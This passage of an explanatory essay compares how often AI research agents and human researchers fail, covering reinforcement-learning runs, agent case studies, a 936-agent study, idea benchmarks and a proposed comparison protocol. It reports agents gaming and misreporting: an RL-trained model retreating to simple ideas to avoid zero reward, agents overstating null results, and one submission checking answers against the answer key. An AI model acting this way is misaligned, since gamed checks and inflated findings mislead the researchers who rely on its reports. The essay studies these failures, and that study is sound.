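The human competition affects how impressive those best results look. The 69.4% on mathematics narrowly beat the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course that had assigned the same problem. On the other problem, the winning recipe cut the time to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry in a public contest, where many people had refined one another's work, took 2.1 minutes. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the winning recipes work on larger models or other data.

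### Why training on the results narrowed the ideas

In a second experiment, Si and colleagues trained the model itself, which evolutionary search does not do. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to propose better ideas. The model proposed 128 or 256 ideas at a time, and the system ran each one and used its score as the reward, with a reward of zero if the code failed.

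The average score rose, and on the mathematics problem it went from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds of training. But the best score in each round fluctuated without improving, and the ideas became much more alike. On the language-model problem, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of the same two proposals at the start, and 119 of 128 were after 68 rounds. One proposal was to swap one standard way of rescaling the model's internal values for another, and the other was to average several saved copies of the model.

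The scoring rule explains much of this. A complicated idea is more likely to contain a bug and score zero, while a simple one nearly always scores something, even if it is no better than the baseline. Ideas that followed long reasoning ran less often than those that followed short reasoning, and the model reasoned less and less during training. If the ideas that run always average 45% accuracy, raising the share that run from 56% to 76% would lift the overall average from 25% to 34%, even if the ideas themselves did not improve.

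An agent can therefore lower its failure rate by becoming less ambitious. Karl and colleagues argued that researchers under pressure to publish may do the same, but here the change took only 68 rounds and is visible in the logs. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing ideas that resembled one another. Neither clearly helped early on, so they stopped those runs.

### Open questions with no score to climb

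Every experiment described so far gave the agent a metric to improve, but the agents in the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, published in August 2026, had only a research question. The human researchers judged both agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting. The agents' problems began after those hypotheses failed.

One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data, such as spreadsheets, is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers who had studied the question, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

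The other question was about the personalities that language models can adopt. The agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped after five hours, when the first method showed some promise. David Africa, one of the human researchers on the project, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The log of the first project shows six failures in six attempts, but the tests were too weak to show that all six approaches were unsound. If a quick test detects a sound idea only 30% of the time (an invented figure), and one of the six approaches was sound, the agent had a 70% chance of rejecting it. Both agents also began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each hasty rejection pushed them towards a less ambitious one.

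Better criticism didn't help much. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims rather than starting again with a new approach. This may be partly because their instructions required a paper and didn't allow them to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

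Kirgis and colleagues repeated the first project with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude Opus 4.8 and saw nearly all the same failures, but the new agent mismanaged its budget differently. It spent most of the money moving from one hypothesis to the next and had little left when it began testing one at a larger scale. It ran out of money after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours unused. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but in both projects the agents were better at proposing ideas than at deciding what to do when one failed.

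### A society of 936 agents

The largest collection of open-ended work by agents is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues posted in November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, most of them experiments on language models with at most 14 billion parameters. People chose the topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

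About 212 of the studies (22.6%) reported support for their main hypothesis. The agents had less reason than people to hide the rest, because the project gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. However, the figure covers only finished studies, so it leaves out ideas that agents tried and dropped along the way.

Not all of the other 77.4% failed, either. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agent treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Some agents mistook technical faults for findings. In one set of results, a self-improvement method appeared to collapse because the service running the model was refusing requests.

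Some of the reported successes were wrong too. An agent editing the project's own journal read the code behind three submissions and found problems in all of them, including a program that checked answers by looking them up in the answer key. Another agent then discovered that test answers had leaked into its own experiment. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. These errors were found because the agents had to deposit their code and data, which few human researchers would do for a failed project.

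Ahmad and colleagues also compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. A proposed fix beat the strongest baseline in 11% of the agents' studies and 76% of the human papers. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem and never proposed a fix, so the other 89% were not all failed fixes. The human papers had all been good enough for a major conference to accept.

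## Which denominator makes a fair comparison

The 11% and 76% in the continual-learning comparison have different denominators, so they can't show whether agents or people are better at research. A fair comparison needs the same denominator for both, and the right one depends on the question. A laboratory short of chips wants the most successes per hour of computing, while a doctoral student with a fixed number of years cares more about successes per year.

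| Denominator | Question it answers | Who tends to look better | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas considered | How good are the raw ideas? | People, who rarely write down the bad ones | Almost none |
| Ideas tested | How often does a chosen idea work? | Whoever screens harder before testing | Two trials with 49 ideas |
| Runs | How much trial and error does a result take? | Whoever packs more into each run | Code histories of published projects |
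| Researcher-hours | How much human work does a success take? | Agents | Hours logged in a few trials |
| Computing | How well does the researcher use the chips? | Whoever thinks longer between experiments | 24 experts on eight problems |
| Money | What does a success cost? | Agents, at current prices | The same 24 experts |
| Finished projects | How good is the completed work? | People, who drop weak projects early | Plenty, but mostly successes |

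These counts can differ widely within one project. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a collection of logged research attempts by agents. The average attempt took 5.4 hours, 25 experiments and 3.7 revisions of the idea. If such an attempt ends in one success, the success rate is 100% per attempt, 21% per version of the idea (counting the original) and 4% per experiment.

The nearest human equivalent comes from version-control histories, which are programmers' dated records of code changes. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 599 papers from NeurIPS 2022 to 2025. A language model grouped the code changes into 13,271 research decisions, with a median of 15 per project. By the end of the recorded histories, researchers had kept 76% of those decisions, replaced about 12%, and abandoned about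 12%.

People kept their decisions about four times as often as Autoresearch kept its edits in one run (18%), but this doesn't show that people are four times as good at choosing what to try. A human decision counts as kept if the code is still there, whether or not it improved a score. Half of the decisions were about how to evaluate the method, such as adding a benchmark, and those are unlikely to fail. People also tend to save a change only once it works. Only 4% of the roughly 15,000 papers that Gong and colleagues started from had a usable history, and all of those came from projects that ended in publication.

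Dividing successes by hours of human work makes agents look best. Kirgis and colleagues let agents work for six days and stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. As supervision falls towards zero, successes per human hour grow without limit, even if the agent's ideas are bad. This denominator is useful for working out how much labour an agent saves, but not for judging its ideas.

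The cost of a success depends heavily on where the work starts. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports on a month in which agents guided by people tried to improve a computer model of cells, at an estimated cost of $7,703. The first $1,220 produced 56% of the improvement, at $170 for each 0.01 added to the score. The rest cost $1,080 per 0.01. An equally skilled person who took over at that point would look about six times as expensive as the agents had been at the start. Prices can also mislead because the project paid only a $200 monthly subscription for one of the AI models, Claude Opus 5, however much computing it used.

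### Ideas that people drop before anyone counts them

The biggest mismatch arises before any experiment. Lee describes how experienced researchers privately learn which approaches fail and pass that knowledge on through mentoring and conversation. A colleague can talk a researcher out of an idea in a minute over lunch, and nobody records it. An agent with the same idea may write the code, run it and log a failure.

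Suppose a person and an agent each have 100 ideas, of which 5 would work. The agent tests all of them and has a hit rate of 5%. The person thinks them over, talks to colleagues and tests 20, including 4 of the 5 good ones. The person's hit rate is 20%, four times the agent's, although both started with equally good ideas.

Screening is a skill that deserves credit when tests are expensive, though it doesn't show that the person has better ideas. When tests are cheap, screening may not be worth the effort. Kanke paid an average of $15.31 for a single agent to propose five small experiments and have all of them carried out, or about $3 each. The experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study earned an average of $119 an hour, so $3 pays for about a minute and a half of their time. An agent that tests everything at that price may have no worse judgment than a person who screens carefully, but less reason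 to use it.

Agents also drop some ideas that are never counted. In Kanke's research teams, two agents drafted experiments separately, a third cut or merged the drafts into a final five, and only those five were counted. Human researchers probably filter their ideas much more strongly, though, because they draw on years of remembered failures.

To make human and agent failure rates comparable, people could write down every idea before they screen any, or agents could choose which of their ideas to test. Kanke's agents ranked their five proposals, but they knew all five would run regardless of rank, so they had little reason to rank them carefully.

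### A low hit rate and many tries

If each idea has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent with a hit rate of 3% that tries 150 ideas has a 99% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.97^150 = 0.99. A researcher with a hit rate of 10% who tries 4 ideas has a 34% chance, since 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.34. Each of the researcher's ideas is more than three times as likely to work, but the agent is almost three times as likely to get at least one success. The researcher would have to try 44 ideas to match the agent's chance of success, while the agent would need 14 to match the researcher's.

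The hit rates are invented, but the numbers of tries are close to those in the alignment trial, where agents tried an average of about 150 methods per problem and people supplied about four ideas. Someone who knew only that the agents had solved a problem and the people had not couldn't tell whose ideas were better. An agent that fails 97% of the time may still be the better choice for anyone who needs one working method and can run enough tests to find it.

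The best score also rises with the number of tries. If every idea's score came from the same bell curve, the best of 4 would be about 1.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 150 about 2.6. More tries also make flukes more likely. If a useless idea has a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one of 4 useless ideas will pass 4% of the time, and at least one of 150 will pass 78% of the time. A winner picked from 150 tries therefore needs a fresh test before anyone compares it with a winner picked from 4.

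All of this assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if they resemble one another. In the extreme case, the 150 ideas are variations on a few themes, and all the ideas on a theme work or fail together. Then n is the number of themes:

| Separate themes among 150 ideas | Chance of at least one success at a 3% hit rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | 99% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 30 | 60% |
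| 14 | 35% |
| 5 | 14% |

With 14 themes, the agent has lost its whole advantage over the researcher with four ideas (if those four are independent).

Agents repeat ideas. On one of Kanke's source papers, the four larger models wrote down the same experiment first, both alone and in teams, in all eight setups. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas and measured how far apart they were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 0. The average distance between two ideas in the same area was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. Mixing models helped only slightly, since ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average.

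Nobody knows how to convert distance in meaning into correlation between outcomes, although a gap of 7.5% seems too small to indicate a collapse into five themes. The human papers may also look more varied than human ideas are, because journals and conferences try not to publish the same idea twice. This tends to remove duplicates from the human sample but not from the AI one.

Repetition can also be sensible. When one version of an idea shows promise, a good researcher tries several more, because each is more likely to work than a random new idea. The agents in the alignment trial found many of their best methods that way. The table understates the chances of an agent that refines a promising idea, but is about right for one that repeats an idea because it can't think of another.

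### Published papers as the standard

Some studies measure how closely agents' ideas resemble published human work instead of counting failures. IdeaTaste, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues released in November 2026, gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four research areas and had them write proposals. A language model summarized the proposals, along with papers published in 2026, under five headings (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan). It then checked how much of each paper's summary also appeared in a proposal, giving rarer matches more weight.

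Even human papers seldom match one another on this test. Depending on the area, other papers from 2026 covered 10.5% to 13.9% of the average paper's summary, which Zhong and colleagues call the human level. Agents reached 18% of that level on average, and 26% on a similar measure of which earlier papers they cited. Each group of agents wrote only 300 proposals, compared with 1,136 to 5,188 human papers in each area. But two models still fell well short when they wrote as many proposals as there were papers.

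The score rewards resemblance to ideas that became papers, almost by definition. If an agent proposes an idea that three human groups also had, tested and abandoned, it gets no credit, although it made the same choice they did. It also gets no credit for a brilliant idea that nobody else has had. The human level doesn't correct for this, because it compares papers with other papers. A fairer baseline would be a set of proposals that people wrote at the end of 2025, many of which would never have become papers.

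A proposal with no human counterpart might be ahead of its time, so Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Proposals with no counterpart got almost the same overall rating as those with one (37.9 and 39.2 out of 100). They scored lower on expected success (46.6 against 54.2), and Zhong and colleagues conclude that they were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. But the reviewers were guessing the results of experiments that nobody ran, and experts have a poor record with such guesses. The papers averaged 70.7, but the researchers behind them could test and revise their methods before publishing. The reviewers also correctly suspected AI in 86% of their reviews of the proposals, which may have lowered the proposals' scores.

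The ratings of individual models are stronger evidence against using resemblance as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the fewest matches and the highest rating, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. These ratings are rough because they rest on 16 proposals per model, but a good measure of taste shouldn't rank the worst-rated model first.

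*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the kinds of research gap that human and AI ideas address. (This is a different Chen from the one who ran the alignment trial.) For each of 11,683 published papers, the researchers identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave summaries of those works to nine models and asked for a new idea. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap. Only 12.1% of the human ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each model. Letting a model reason for longer raised the share, in one small model from 49.7% to 71.1%.

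Publication could have produced part of this difference, because people may also have many bridging ideas that fail more often or interest reviewers less. But if 47.1% of human ideas were bridging ideas and only 12.1% of published ones were, a bridging idea would have to be about 6.5 times less likely than other ideas to be published. For human ideas to match the 64.2%, it would have to be 13 times less likely. Such a strong filter against one common type of idea seems implausible, so the models probably favour bridging more than people do.

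The task may encourage the preference for combining methods, since a model that is given a handful of papers and asked to find gaps across them will naturally try to connect them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan saw the same preference with other instructions, but the models still had only those few papers to work from, while human researchers also draw on their own failed attempts. Nobody tested the ideas, so combining methods might be dull and still produce a decent share of ideas that work.

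### The same chips for people and models

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, gave people and models the same problems and computing budget and measured what each achieved, so the comparison doesn't depend on published papers. The eight problems cover areas such as selecting training data and training small language models. Each researcher, human or AI, had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and described experiments in words. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for all of them and wasn't told whether it was working for a person or a model.

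Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison. Each model made six attempts per problem, and all six counted towards its average.

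The main measure is a ratio of computing times:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach it

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert finished with after 40, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's average of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) is like taking about 17 hours to match the best expert's final 40-hour result.

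The comparison gives people an advantage, because it sets the best of about three human attempts against the model's average. If human and model scores followed the same bell curve, the best of three human attempts would still be expected to score 0.85 standard deviations above the model's average. The alignment trial favored the agents instead, because it compared the best of about 150 agent attempts with a few human ideas.

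Other features put the people at a disadvantage. They had to learn an unfamiliar way of working, and a monitor rejected on average 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no chip time. The interval treats the human results as fixed, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about how another 24 experts would have done.

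The size of the model's lead depends on the measure:

| Measure | Human experts | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score (simple baseline = 0, best human = 1) | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Chip time to reach the same score | 40 hours | about 17 hours | 2.3 |
| Experiments proposed per attempt | 48.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Cost per attempt | $9,123 | $282 | 32 |

The number of experiments is the least reliable of these denominators, because people usually changed one thing at a time, while at least one of the models, Claude Fable 5.1, packed several training runs into a single experiment. The model's attempts also cost less, so for the price of one human attempt, a laboratory could buy 32 of them and keep the best.

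Somebody else chose the problems in TasteVal, and each came with a reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of them. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. No human expert tried the harder version, so people's performance might have dropped just as much.

### Ordinary failure or a real gap

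A complete log of a good researcher's ideas would probably contain mostly failures. In the two trials that counted every assigned human idea, a large share fell short, even though the researchers had picked the ideas themselves. Miyai and colleagues, whose system needed about ten ideas for each success, remark that AI ideas don't always work and neither do those of human scientists. On this view, agents seem to have poor judgment mainly because their logs include the kinds of failures that people forget.

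Even the two papers that experts rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues can be read this way. The study used only research questions that people had already turned into conference submissions, so every human project in the comparison had produced a paper. The human researchers had worked for months, while the agents had six days. The researchers also said that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, some of which may also have failed. The best model won in TasteVal, where people and models got the same problems and chip time.

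The argument for a real gap between agents and human researchers rests on what agents do after a failure, which the choice of denominator can't explain. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI, warns that agents often treat a crash as proof that a method doesn't work. In one case, an agent's code ran out of memory and the agent concluded that the method couldn't handle larger problems, but the cause was a needlessly large table of numbers in the code. Once that was fixed, the method significantly outperformed the baseline. An unfiltered log would count such a case as a failed idea, even though a more patient researcher would have found that the method worked.

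Jaffe and Sherburn saw a milder form of the same weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with another seed and rarely stopped one partway because the idea looked bad. The strongest human experts measured the noise floor in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues abandoned their most ambitious ideas after hasty tests. They had plenty of time left and more than half of their model credits unspent, so a lack of time or money doesn't explain the weak tests.

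There is less evidence on choosing problems. Kanke cites a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, on four leading AI companies in February and March 2026. The report gives no sign that agents were choosing research directions or allocating money at any of them. This may be because agents couldn't make such decisions well, since the companies would have every reason to automate them if agents could. But caution could also explain it, and the models have improved since. In Kanke's study, 66% of the agents' experiments built on the source paper, 24% checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. Nobody knows what the percentages would be for people, so we can't tell whether the agents were more timid than human researchers.

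Comparing AI agents with humans can change how the agents' results look. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI models' final solutions and found none with a truly new component. The human experts' solutions had none either, and mostly combined published methods, as the better model attempts did.

Nobody has shown that agents have lower hit rates than people. There is better evidence that agents respond poorly to failure, because researchers could read logs of what the agents did, but it comes from a handful of cases and partly from older models. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, had a compute multiplier of 0.84, little more than a third of Opus 5.5's.

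### A protocol for comparing people and agents

Kanke's study, in which separate agents attempted every registered experiment, is the closest to a fair test so far, but it had no human participants. Kanke suggests giving human researchers and agents the same budget to divide among their own proposals.

Researchers and agents receive the same 20 starting points, each with working code and a well-tuned baseline. For a fixed period, both write one line for every idea they have, including those they would normally dismiss. They then choose which ideas to test and estimate each one's chance of success, and the organizers lock both lists before any tests run. The organizers test all the chosen ideas and a random sample of the rejected ones. The hit rate is the share of chosen ideas that succeed, and comparing it with the success rate of the rejected ideas shows how much the screening helped. This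 would separate the quality of a participant's ideas from their skill at choosing among them.

An editor rewrites all the ideas in one format, because reviewers can often recognize AI writing. Coding agents then carry out the ideas without knowing who proposed them. The organizers should use at least two coding agents and assign the ideas to them at random. In Kanke's study, AI auditors judged 18% of Claude Opus 5.5's experiments unsound, compared with 3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. If one agent had handled all the human ideas and the other all the AI ideas, that difference alone could have decided the result. Kanke also deleted the results that came with each submission and repeated the evaluation on a clean machine, and the organizers could do the same.

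The organizers set the threshold for success. If participants set their own, a cautious one would fail more often just for choosing a stricter test. The threshold should be a gain over the baseline clearly larger than the noise floor.

An equal budget could mean equal chip time or equal money, and at TasteVal's prices an agent with equal money could make 32 attempts for every human attempt. The simplest solution is to report the best result at every budget level, once in chip-hours and once in dollars. Participants should be free to revise an idea after seeing its results, as long as they stay within the budget, because a plan that forbids changes would suit machine learning badly. The study should record each revision under the original idea, so that it can report how often the first version worked and how often the final one did.

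Every chosen idea stays in the denominator, even if its proposer quits or the money runs out. If the code crashes, the coding agent gets a fixed amount of time to repair it. If the code still doesn't run, the idea counts against the hit rate but gets its own label, so nobody mistakes a software failure for evidence against the idea.

Along with the hit rate, the study reports the gain per tested idea, which is the hit rate multiplied by the average gain of the ideas that worked. This gives participants who test risky ideas credit for rare but large gains. The gains should be measured in a second test of each successful idea, with new seeds and preferably a larger model, because the scores that qualified these ideas as successes will be too high.

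The study needs about 200 chosen ideas from each side to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% hit rate from a 20% one, and more if the ideas are similar. If an agent proposes ten ideas per starting point and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, its 200 ideas give only as much information as 105 independent ones. Extra money is therefore better spent on more starting points than on more ideas for each.

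Adding 50 rejected ideas from each side would bring the total to 500. One of Opus 5.5's 40-hour attempts cost $282, so testing all 500 ideas at that price would cost $141,000. Paying experts up to $1,200 for each of their 200 chosen ideas, as in the alignment trial, would add at most $240,000.

Participants in this study still wouldn't choose their own problems. A second round could let humans and AI agents pick any question within a field and have experts judge the finished work without knowing who did it. That round would be much smaller because each human project could take months, and its results would be noisier because experts often disagree about finished papers.
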